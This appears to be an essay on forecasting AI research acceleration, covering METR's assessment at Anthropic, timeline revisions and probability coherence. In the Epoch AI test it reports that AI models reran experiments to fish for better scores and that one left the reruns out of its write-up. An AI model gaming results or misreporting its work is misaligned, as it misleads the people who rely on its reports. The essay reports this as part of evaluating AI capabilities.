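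An on-trend result can count against an early break. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by 2033. The year's results gave its author more reason to trust METR's fast trend, but the author had also thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite likely, and its absence mattered more. In most scenarios with full automation before 2028, progress would now have to break from the trend.

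Although progress was faster in 2026, Cotra doesn't think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes. People she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too optimistic, and most of the forecasts that came true early involved tasks that suit AI. Her results give her good reason to expect the next mathematical milestone sooner, but much less reason to bring forward the date when an AI can run a research laboratory, since that job has more in common with organising a wedding than with mathematics.

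## How far evidence of accelerating research should move a forecast

Benchmark scores can show that AI is improving faster, but not why. The pace may keep rising if AI is speeding up AI research, but it may level off or fall if the cause is one unusually large model or a new training method. AI companies hold most of the records that could distinguish these causes, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine many of its own.

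### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

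The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
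| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the noise within one analysis. The wider range matters more to a forecaster, because 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its scores the better guide.

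METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet contribute highly significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". These findings concern well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well they apply to other work.

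An acceleration of this size can happen without AI speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an equally large acceleration to April 2024, when AI could do far less research than it can now.

### A jump, a steeper slope or an artefact

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the company's earlier models, so a chart of AECI scores could show one jump followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz thinks that reading was defensible from the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. dprkay still thinks the pace is now about double the old rate, but suspects it was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

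*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may belong to a new tier of larger models, in which case the jump could be temporary. METR's confidence about compute doesn't clearly rule this out. As dprkay observes, METR may mean only that compute didn't start growing faster, which could be true even if one model used an unusually large amount.

Interviews point to other causes too. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, one called hiring the biggest factor and another called it one of the two biggest. A third preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

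Benchmark results can also be misleading. Anthropic's models increasingly score near the top of its benchmarks, so small differences in a few hard tests can move the index. Epoch AI says frequent releases can also make progress look faster, but it corrected for this in its own study and still found the 2024 acceleration.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour speed-up

Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace to how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She treats an AI's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, so their growth rates add. Suppose compute contributes growth *c* and algorithms contribute growth *a*. If total growth doubles while compute keeps growing as before, then:

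*new algorithmic growth ÷ old algorithmic growth = (2(c + a) − c)/a = 2 + c/a*

If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, and combines them with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function:

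*pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5*

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement takes more work. She calls the figure very uncertain. It means that the researchers get ten days of work done each calendar day, not that each researcher has become a team of ten.

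The table shows how the answer depends on the starting figure and on how much labour matters. It assumes that compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and it leaves out the final adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Labour speed-up needed if labour's exponent is 0.7 | If it is 0.5, as Cotra assumes | If it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
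| 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 19 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |

People who think experiments are the main bottleneck would choose an exponent like 0.3. They then have to believe either that Anthropic's researchers work 39 times as fast or that AI didn't double the pace, and the second seems much more likely. Davidson, who trusts METR's result, rejects such a severe bottleneck instead. The calculation alone doesn't show who is right.

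Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate a speed-up of about twelve times, but this support is weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic's engineers were writing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

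Experiments haven't settled how much AI speeds up programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, recall that METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower, though the programmers thought the tools had made them faster. In a second trial, many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. They are probably the people AI helps most, so the trial would understate its benefit. Surveys may therefore overestimate the speedup while trials underestimate it.

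### The AI Futures Project's revision

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives about the same number, 1.72. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had published forecasts from its model of AI progress. Even in the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

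The group mainly forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

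| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulated futures that match METR's figure | February 2027 |

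The five dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Each draws on METR's assessment, Anthropic's records or the impressions of Anthropic's employees, so one error could shift several of them.

In the last method, the group kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds progress up 1.7-fold by November 2026. This applies Bayes' rule inside the model, which works well if the model is basically right. But fewer than one in 25 of the futures from the model's most aggressive version were that fast, so the February date comes from an unusual minority. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because AI's influence was growing more slowly in the remaining futures.

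A surprise should also reduce confidence in the model itself. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 90% chance that the model was sound and a 10% chance that it was badly wrong in some unspecified way. She gave the result a 4% chance if the model was sound and a 20% chance if it was badly wrong. After seeing the result, she should be only 64% sure that the model is sound. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error but reached no strong conclusion. Until they find the cause, their simple extrapolations should get at least as much weight as the filtered model.

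Other forecasters reacted less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. But he also reports that Christiano, who had long argued for a relatively gradual takeoff, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

### Epoch AI's test of independent research

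A month before METR's report, Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a research project from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent technique from human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing that technique.

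On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch accounted for that and excluded gains from outside the task's rules. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the aim was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol omitted the reruns from its write-up.

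GPT-6 Astra seemed to recall the human technique and got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failures. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. They also stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

These results are compatible with METR's, because AI can speed up researchers who choose the ideas and check the results even if it can't replace them. METR found no highly significant contributions by AI alone. Epoch's test covered a single technique, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better than the ones it used. Someone might have given the models an 80% chance of failing even if AI drives rapid progress, and a 95% chance if it doesn't. Their failure would then favor the second possibility by only 1.2 to 1.

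The test is stronger evidence against the earliest forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher. In a typical future that passed the AI Futures Project's filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. An AI with that much taste could still lack other skills, but Epoch's results make such futures less plausible.

Cotra's tenfold speed-up would require AI to help with nearly everything researchers do, including choosing ideas and checking results. If researchers spend a tenth of their time on work that AI can't speed up, they can never become more than ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Toner, Beers and colleagues write in *When AI Builds AI* that some people see the growing use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an extension of ordinary software tools.

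### Faster research and runaway research

A forecaster could accept that AI has doubled the pace of progress and still doubt that the pace will keep rising. In a simple feedback loop, each gain in AI's ability speeds up research enough to produce a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is below one, the gains add up to a limit:

*total gain = first gain × (1 + r + r² + …) = first gain/(1 − r)*

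With *r* = 0.5, each round of the loop brings half the gain of the one before, so the total approaches twice the first gain. If *r* is above one, the gains keep getting larger until something else stops them.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Naam (2026) estimated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That would put *r* between 0.1 and 0.2 in this simple version, so the loop would add only 11% to 25% to any first gain. He relied partly on seeing no sign of acceleration, and METR's report weakens that evidence. His argument that each advance takes more resources than the last does not depend on that evidence, and Cotra assumes the same in her own calculation. Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

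After METR's report, Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. METR's findings suggest to him that a modest rise in AI's ability now adds much more research labour than he had thought. His main reason for doubt is still that compute may later become a bottleneck. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway loop.

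### A worked update

The numbers in this example are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose "strong research feedback" means that AI already makes Anthropic's progress at least half as fast again as it would otherwise be. A forecaster gives this a 20% chance. She thinks METR had a 50% chance of reporting a near-doubling if it is true and a 4% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 12.5, so:

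*odds = 1:4 × 12.5 = 12.5:4, or a probability of 76%*

Now she allows a 30% chance that the measurement is an artefact, for example of the choice of benchmarks. An artefact would produce a near-doubling half the time whether or not there is strong feedback. The chance of METR's result becomes:

*with strong feedback: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 50%*

*without it: 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50% = 17.8%*

The likelihood ratio falls to 2.8 and the probability to 41%. Her estimate of the chance that the measurement is an artefact also rises, from 30% to 62%, because in a world without strong feedback an artefact explains the result much better than a sound measurement does. A surprising result should often make a forecaster both more confident in the new hypothesis and more suspicious of the data.

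The 4% needs to be checked as carefully as the 30%. It has to include every real acceleration with a cause other than research feedback, such as a better training method. A forecaster can't use the AI Futures Project's figure of under 4% for this, because it came from a model that already included research feedback. Epoch found one near-doubling in about four years of earlier data, so a forecaster might reasonably use 20% a year instead.

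| Chance that the measurement is an artefact | Chance of the result without strong feedback, if the measurement is sound | Probability of strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 76% |
| 10% | 4% | 59% |
| 30% | 4% | 41% |
| 50% | 4% | 32% |
| 0% | 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 20% | 30% |

If she starts at 20% and assumes the acceleration is not an artefact, a doubled pace raises her probability to only 38%. METR's guess about the cause could then raise it to 65%, if METR is three times as likely to attribute most of the acceleration to AI when that is true as when it is false. Much of the case for strong feedback therefore depends on the guess about AI's share rather than on the 1.9 figure, and outsiders are least able to check the reasons for that guess.

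### Evidence that outsiders cannot inspect

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR reports that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure about it.

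A reader who can't see the evidence has to treat METR's conclusion as testimony and ask how often METR would reach it if it were false. METR had some safeguards. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Because one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

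Anthropic's statements in August show why access to the private version of its report matters. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied 1.97. Someone who took the public statement to mean "well below two" would have been surprised in November by something Anthropic already considered plausible in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold,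 though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Mowshowitz complains that people should have updated earlier, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's report. He has a point, because a forecaster who expects a report to raise her estimate should raise it beforehand. But a reader who had doubted Anthropic's statement about itself could reasonably update when METR, an outside evaluator, confirmed it.

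She shouldn't revise her forecast again each time another forecaster revises theirs. The AI Futures Project names METR's report as the biggest influence on its revision, and Cotra's calculation starts from the same doubling. Neither had seen the redacted evidence. Their reasoning may be useful, but their shorter timelines mostly reflect METR's finding, which she has already counted.

### Tests named in advance

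Some forecasters said beforehand what they expected or what would change their minds. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* committed to radically shortening timelines if the fourfold figure proved true. By its definition, the figure would be true if Anthropic were indifferent between its AI tools and having no AI but employees who each did four hours' work in every hour. The definition is clear, but nobody can run that experiment, so people can still disagree about whether the condition has been met.

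*METR Time Horizons* made predictions that are easier to check. It predicted that the fast growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. It also predicted that AI would not double the pace of companies' research until around early 2028, when models would have horizons of about six months. METR now reports that the pace has doubled, while the best measured horizons are about a work week. Either AI speeds up research at much shorter horizons than the post assumed, or something other than AI caused much of the doubling.

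We could use AECI scores over the next year to tell some of the explanations apart. dprkay reads METR's chart as showing a recent trend of about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend was about 15. The table shows the gain we would expect from November 2026 under each explanation, if Anthropic keeps adding tests that its models can't already pass.

| Explanation | Gain by May 2027 | Gain by November 2027 |
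|---|---|---|
| One-off jump, then the old pace | 8 | 15 |
| Faster pace that stays steady | 15 | 29 |
| Pace that keeps doubling every year | 17 | 42 |

Six months should be enough to notice a return to the old pace, but it won't be enough to tell a steady pace from an accelerating one. The forecasts for those two paces differ by only two or three points, and dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models with the same date on METR's chart. A year would make the difference clear, but by then Anthropic may have automated much more of its research.

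A steady fast pace still wouldn't show that AI was the cause. Epoch plans to expand and repeat its research test, which would help if each new round used a human technique that the models hadn't seen. METR has also examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that AI has sped them up. These records can't show what happens inside Anthropic, but anyone can check them. Wider effects will probably come too late to serve as a warning. METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, defined a threefold acceleration of AI progress and asked about consequences such as an unprecedented rise in the world's energy use.

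A forecaster can decide now how much each result will change her estimate. Suppose she puts the probability of strong feedback at 41%, and thinks the AECI gain by May has an 80% chance of exceeding 12 points if there is strong feedback and a 40% chance if there isn't. A gain above 12 points would raise her estimate to 58%, and a smaller one would lower it to 19%.

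## Whether belief can be coherently split between scenarios

A forecaster who gives 60% to AI's current trend continuing and 40% to a break can seem to be refusing to choose between contradictory outlooks. Critics may say that she has no real view and can claim to have been right whatever happens. Scott Alexander comes close to accusing himself of this in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where he prefers the later of two AI Futures Project forecasters' dates partly "for cowardly Outside View reasons".

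A forecaster who puts 60% on the trend continuing and 40% on a break can't claim to have been right whatever happens. Her Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.16 if the trend continues and 0.36 if it breaks, while someone who gave the correct outcome 90% will score 0.01. She also doesn't believe two contradictory things, just as a doctor who puts 70% on flu and 30% on malaria doesn't think the patient has a bit of each. The more serious worry is that her probabilities might be inconsistent with each other.

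### The Dutch book test

Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if an event happens, and her price in dollars is her probability of the event. She gives a 70% chance that AI will manage year-long software tasks by the end of 2030 and, on another day, a 40% chance that it won't. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for a total of $1.10. Exactly one of them pays, so she loses ten cents either way. If her two probabilities had added up to 90%, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for 90 cents, and she would again have lost ten cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

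The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Under the theorem, anyone whose probabilities break one of three rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets at their own prices that guarantees them a loss. Every probability must lie between 0 and 1, a certainty must have probability 1, and if two things can't both happen, the probability that either happens must be the sum of their probabilities. In 1955 two mathematicians independently proved the converse, that if someone's probabilities obey the rules, no finite set of such bets can guarantee them a loss.

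A mixture forecast passes this test. If *w* is the probability that the trend continues, then:

*probability of an event = w × its probability if the trend continues + (1 − w) × its probability if there is a break*

If the predictions within each scenario obey the rules of probability, the mixture does too. An average of two numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1. A certainty gets probability *w* + (1 − *w*), which is 1. And if probabilities add up correctly within each scenario, their weighted averages also do.

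Philosophers dispute how much the test proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can refuse to bet, and that the forecaster would be certain to profit if the bookmaker took the other side of the same bets. Hájek answers the second objection by assuming that people accept bets that favor them as well as exactly fair ones. The rules can also be too demanding, because they require complete confidence in every logical truth, including those nobody has proved yet.

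Coherence is also a weak requirement. Someone who is 99% sure that all AI research will stop tomorrow is coherent as long as she assigns 1% to it continuing. A 60–40 split is therefore consistent with the Dutch book argument, but a forecaster still needs evidence for those weights.

### A mixture is not a midpoint

Suppose the best AI has a time horizon of one hour, and a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the horizon will double every 12 months or every 4 months. After two years, the horizon would be 4 hours on the slow trend and 64 hours on the fast one. If she compromises on 16 hours, the midpoint when counted in doublings, her forecast matches a horizon that doubles every six months, a possibility to which she gave no weight.

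There isn't even a single way to compromise. If she averages the two doubling times, she gets eight months, which implies a horizon of 8 hours, but if she averages the two horizons, she gets 34 hours.

The difference between a mixture and a midpoint matters most when she has to give probabilities. Suppose about two-thirds of the measurements fall between half and double the value the true trend predicts. The table compares an equal mixture of the two trends with a forecast centred on 16 hours.

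| Measured horizon after two years | Mixture | Midpoint forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under 8 hours | 42% | 16% |
| 8 to 32 hours | 16% | 68% |
| Over 32 hours | 42% | 16% |

The midpoint forecaster is fairly confident that the outcome will fall in the one range that the mixture makes unlikely. The mixture is also much wider, with 10th and 90th percentiles of about 2 and 115 hours, compared with about 7 and 39 for the midpoint forecast.

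Todd says his hedged forecasts from early 2025 were "often halfway between the two" trends he was considering. These forecasts proved too low, and he also gave too little weight to further acceleration. At the end of 2025 he corrected for the hedging, and his forecasts became more accurate.

If a survey accepts only one number and penalises the square of the error in doublings, the halfway figure of 16 hours is the best answer in this example. Its expected penalty is 5, compared with 9 for naming either trend. But it would be a mistake to read 16 hours as a description of what will probably happen.

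### How evidence changes the weights

A mixture also gives the forecaster a rule for learning. After one year, the slow trend predicts a horizon of 2 hours and the fast trend predicts 8. Suppose the measurement is 8 hours, exactly on the fast trend and two doublings above the slow one. If the errors follow a bell curve in doublings, with a standard deviation of one doubling, then:

*likelihood ratio = e^(2²/2) = e² ≈ 7.4*

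She started with equal weights, so the odds are now 7.4 to 1 in favor of the fast trend, a probability of 88%. The probability she gives to a measurement over 32 hours at the end of the second year rises from 42% to 74%. If she had measured 4 hours instead, the ratio would have been 1 and her weights wouldn't have changed.

Someone who started from the midpoint would have expected 4 hours after one year. On seeing 8 hours, she would have no rule for deciding whether growth was faster than she thought or the measurement was noisy.

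How far the weights shift depends on the quality of the data. If measurements scattered by a factor of three, the same result would favor the fast trend by only 2.2 to 1 and raise its probability to 69%. With good data, the weights soon shift heavily toward one trend. A forecaster who still says 50–50 after several clear results on the fast trend is ignoring evidence rather than hedging.

### Changes of mind that one can foresee

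Before the measurement arrives, the forecaster's probability for the fast trend has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold afterwards, each weighted by how likely she is to hold it. If she were certain that the result would move her to 88%, she should be at 88% already.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had been working for Open Philanthropy, used this rule in a 2023 essay about people who get much more worried each time they try a new AI model. In his example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then still in the future, will be frighteningly capable. She would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her probability today should therefore be:

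*0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%*

She can predict which way she will probably change her mind, since her estimate has an 80% chance of rising. But it would rise by only 8 points, and otherwise it would fall by 32, so the average change is zero.

Suppose she says a catastrophe would be only 20% likely even with a frightening GPT-6, but would raise her estimate to 50% on seeing the model. Carlsmith imagines offering her $30 for a ticket that would pay its holder $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale happening only if GPT-6 is frightening. She agrees, because she expects to value the ticket at $20. If a frightening model arrives, she values the ticket at $50, and she loses $20 if she buys it back at that price. A bookmaker can make her loss certain by also charging her $16 for a ticket that pays $20 if GPT-6 is frightening, which is a fair price if she thinks that 80% likely. She then loses $16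 whether or not GPT-6 is frightening.

Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. He had published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% estimate that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if people build it. He realised that he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when he faced such systems.

The rule also limits how much more confident anyone can expect to become. The chance that a probability will grow *x*-fold can't be more than 1/*x*. A forecaster who gives a radical break a 2% chance can therefore give at most a 20% chance that her estimate will ever reach 10%. If she thinks that a doubling in the pace of AI research would raise her estimate to 10%, and that such a doubling has a 50% chance of happening, her estimate should already be at least 5%.

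Someone can still expect to grow steadily more worried without making a mistake. Carlsmith credits Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death at the start is 8%. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%. A person who thinks that AGI is likely, and that it carries a small risk, is in the same position. She should expect her worry to rise a little as AGI gets closer, but a leap to 50% would need new evidence about the risk itself.

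*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* discusses people who slowly raise their probability over a long time and are told to jump straight to where it is heading. That advice can be wrong. Suppose the chance of a month without a setback in AI progress is 96% if a break is coming and 80% if it isn't. Twelve such months would raise a forecaster's probability of a break from 20% to 69% in small steps. She would not have been justified in starting at 69%, because a setback in the first month would have cut her estimate from 20% to 5%.

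The rule applies only to future beliefs that the forecaster trusts. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a fear of flying who knows she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane. She has no reason to raise her estimate beforehand. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI, because he will have seen much more of it by then.

### Pooling other people's forecasts

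A forecaster can combine several experts' probabilities in two standard ways. A linear pool takes their ordinary weighted average, as a mixture does. A logarithmic (or geometric) pool takes their geometric average and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

In the first three rows of the table below, two experts have equal weights. One gives a break a 1% chance and the other gives it 50%. They then see evidence that is ten times as likely if there is a break than if there isn't. In the last row, both experts give a break 50% but disagree about the alternatives. One gives 49% to a steady trend and 1% to a slowdown, and the other gives the reverse.

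| Case | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 25.5% | 9% |
| Pool the opinions, then update the result | 77% | 50% |
| Update each expert, then pool | 50% | 50% |
| Both experts say 50%, with three outcomes | 50% | 78% |

The last row shows that when experts agree on the probability of an event, linear pooling keeps that probability, however much they differ about other things. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reports a theorem that, with more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools both keep unanimous opinions and make the pooled probability of an event depend solely on the experts' probabilities for that event. The logarithmic pool gives the break 78% because it lowers the probabilities of the outcomes on which the experts disagree, leaving more for the break.

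As the middle rows show, logarithmic (or geometric) pooling gives the same answer whether the evidence arrives before or after the experts' opinions are pooled, which Dietrich calls external Bayesianity. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, add that a geometric pool can match what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from learning other people's opinions. When everyone starts from the same prior, a linear pool can do this only in trivial cases.

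The linear pool's two answers differ because the second was calculated with fixed weights. The expert who gave a break a 50% probability had in effect assigned the evidence about five times the probability that the other expert did. If the weights are probabilities that each expert is right, her weight should rise from 50% to 83%, and the linear pool then gives 77% in either order. Linear averaging therefore suits a forecaster mixing scenarios, provided the forecaster updates the weights. Logarithmic pooling works better for a panel whose members keep fixed weights.

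Both methods can be too cautious if the experts know different things. Suppose two people start at 20%, learn separate facts and each end at 50%. Each fact had a likelihood ratio of 4, so someone who knew both would be at 80%, but both methods give 50%. Dietrich and List favor multiplying opinions rather than averaging them when the information is private. Most AI forecasters look at the same public charts, so this matters less for them, but METR's staff have seen Anthropic records that other forecasters haven't.

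### Where splitting goes wrong

A forecaster may want to trust each adviser most on the subject that adviser knows best. The forecaster in the next table relies mainly on a sceptic to judge whether AI progress will level off and mainly on an enthusiast to judge whether it will speed up.

| Outcome by 2030 | Sceptic | Enthusiast | Weight on the sceptic | Her probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress levels off | 60% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
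| Trend continues | 35% | 40% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Progress speeds up | 5% | 50% | 20% | 41% |

Her probabilities add to 128.5%. If she buys a ticket that pays $1 on each outcome, at prices matching her probabilities, she spends $1.285 and gets back $1. Dietrich and List note that weights that vary with the event can break the addition rule this way. The same thing happens to someone who treats a break as a remote possibility when planning her pension and as an even chance when arguing about regulation.

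The forecaster can still use different past cases to estimate what AI can do and how fast people adopt it, but she then needs probabilities for the combinations of the two.

Scenarios can also overlap. If one is "the trend continues" and another is "AI speeds up AI research", a world in which the trend continues because AI speeds up the research belongs to both. A forecaster who gives them 60% and 40% has counted that world twice or hasn't decided where it belongs. She can avoid this by using something measurable to define the scenarios, such as the doubling time during 2027.

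A gap between scenarios is harder to notice, because the probabilities still add up to 100%. In the earlier example, an 8-hour measurement raised the fast trend to 88% only because the forecaster had ruled out all but two trends. If she had split her belief equally among doubling times of 12, 6 and 4 months, the same measurement would have put the fast trend at 57% and the middle one at 35%.

The problem is worse when the result is outside both forecasts. A measurement of 64 hours after one year would favor the fast trend over the slow one by about 3,000 to 1, even though a result that high had only about a one in 700 chance under the fast trend. She would be almost certain of a hypothesis that had just failed badly. She could instead have kept 5% for "something else", spread evenly over ten doublings, and split the rest equally between the two trends. The measurement would then have raised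 that 5% to 70%, giving her good reason to look for a new explanation.

A forecaster who averages her probability with someone else's may count evidence twice if she has already used theirs. Suppose she was at 75%, read a sceptic's paper and came down to 60%. If she then averages her 60% with the sceptic's 10%, she gets 35%, and the paper's arguments have lowered her estimate twice. She may still have good reason to move closer to him if he knows things that he didn't write down or has judged similar questions better than she has. His disagreement is then evidence about her own reliability, separate from the arguments she has already considered.

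Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. That leaves 25% for later dates or never. He attributes this last 25% partly to the chance that he is fundamentally wrong and partly to what he calls a naive overuse of the rule that nothing ever happens. He also wants to leave room for the outside view, because smart people such as the normal-technology writers think slow progress is possible.

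Alexander's dates are coherent, whether or not his motive is cowardice. He thinks 2031 is the most likely year but has a median of 2034, so the dates aren't a midpoint. However, he may be counting one argument twice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that adoption will be slow, which Alexander already covers in his separate forecast of the delay between AGI and its widespread use. Their argument is a much stronger reason to lengthen that delay than to expect AGI to arrive late.

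Alexander's readers can make a similar mistake. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's current dates, so someone who averages his forecast with the project's is largely counting the project's forecast twice.

### Giving a range instead of a number

A forecaster might object that she has no idea whether to give a break a probability of 10% or 80%, and that any single number would be made up. The survey *Opinion Pooling* lists imprecise probabilities as one way to combine opinions. With these, she holds a set of probabilities instead of one. If her set runs from 10% to 80%, she will buy a ticket that pays a dollar if a break happens at any price below 10 cents, and sell one at any price above 80 cents. Between those prices, she has no definite preference.

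She can still learn from evidence by updating every probability in the set. A likelihood ratio of 7.4 in favor of a break turns 10% into 45% and 80% into 97%, so the range rises and narrows. But if she starts with everything from 0% to 100%, ordinary evidence can never narrow the range, because it can't move either endpoint. To learn anything, she has to rule out the extremes in advance, which takes some of the judgement she was trying to avoid.

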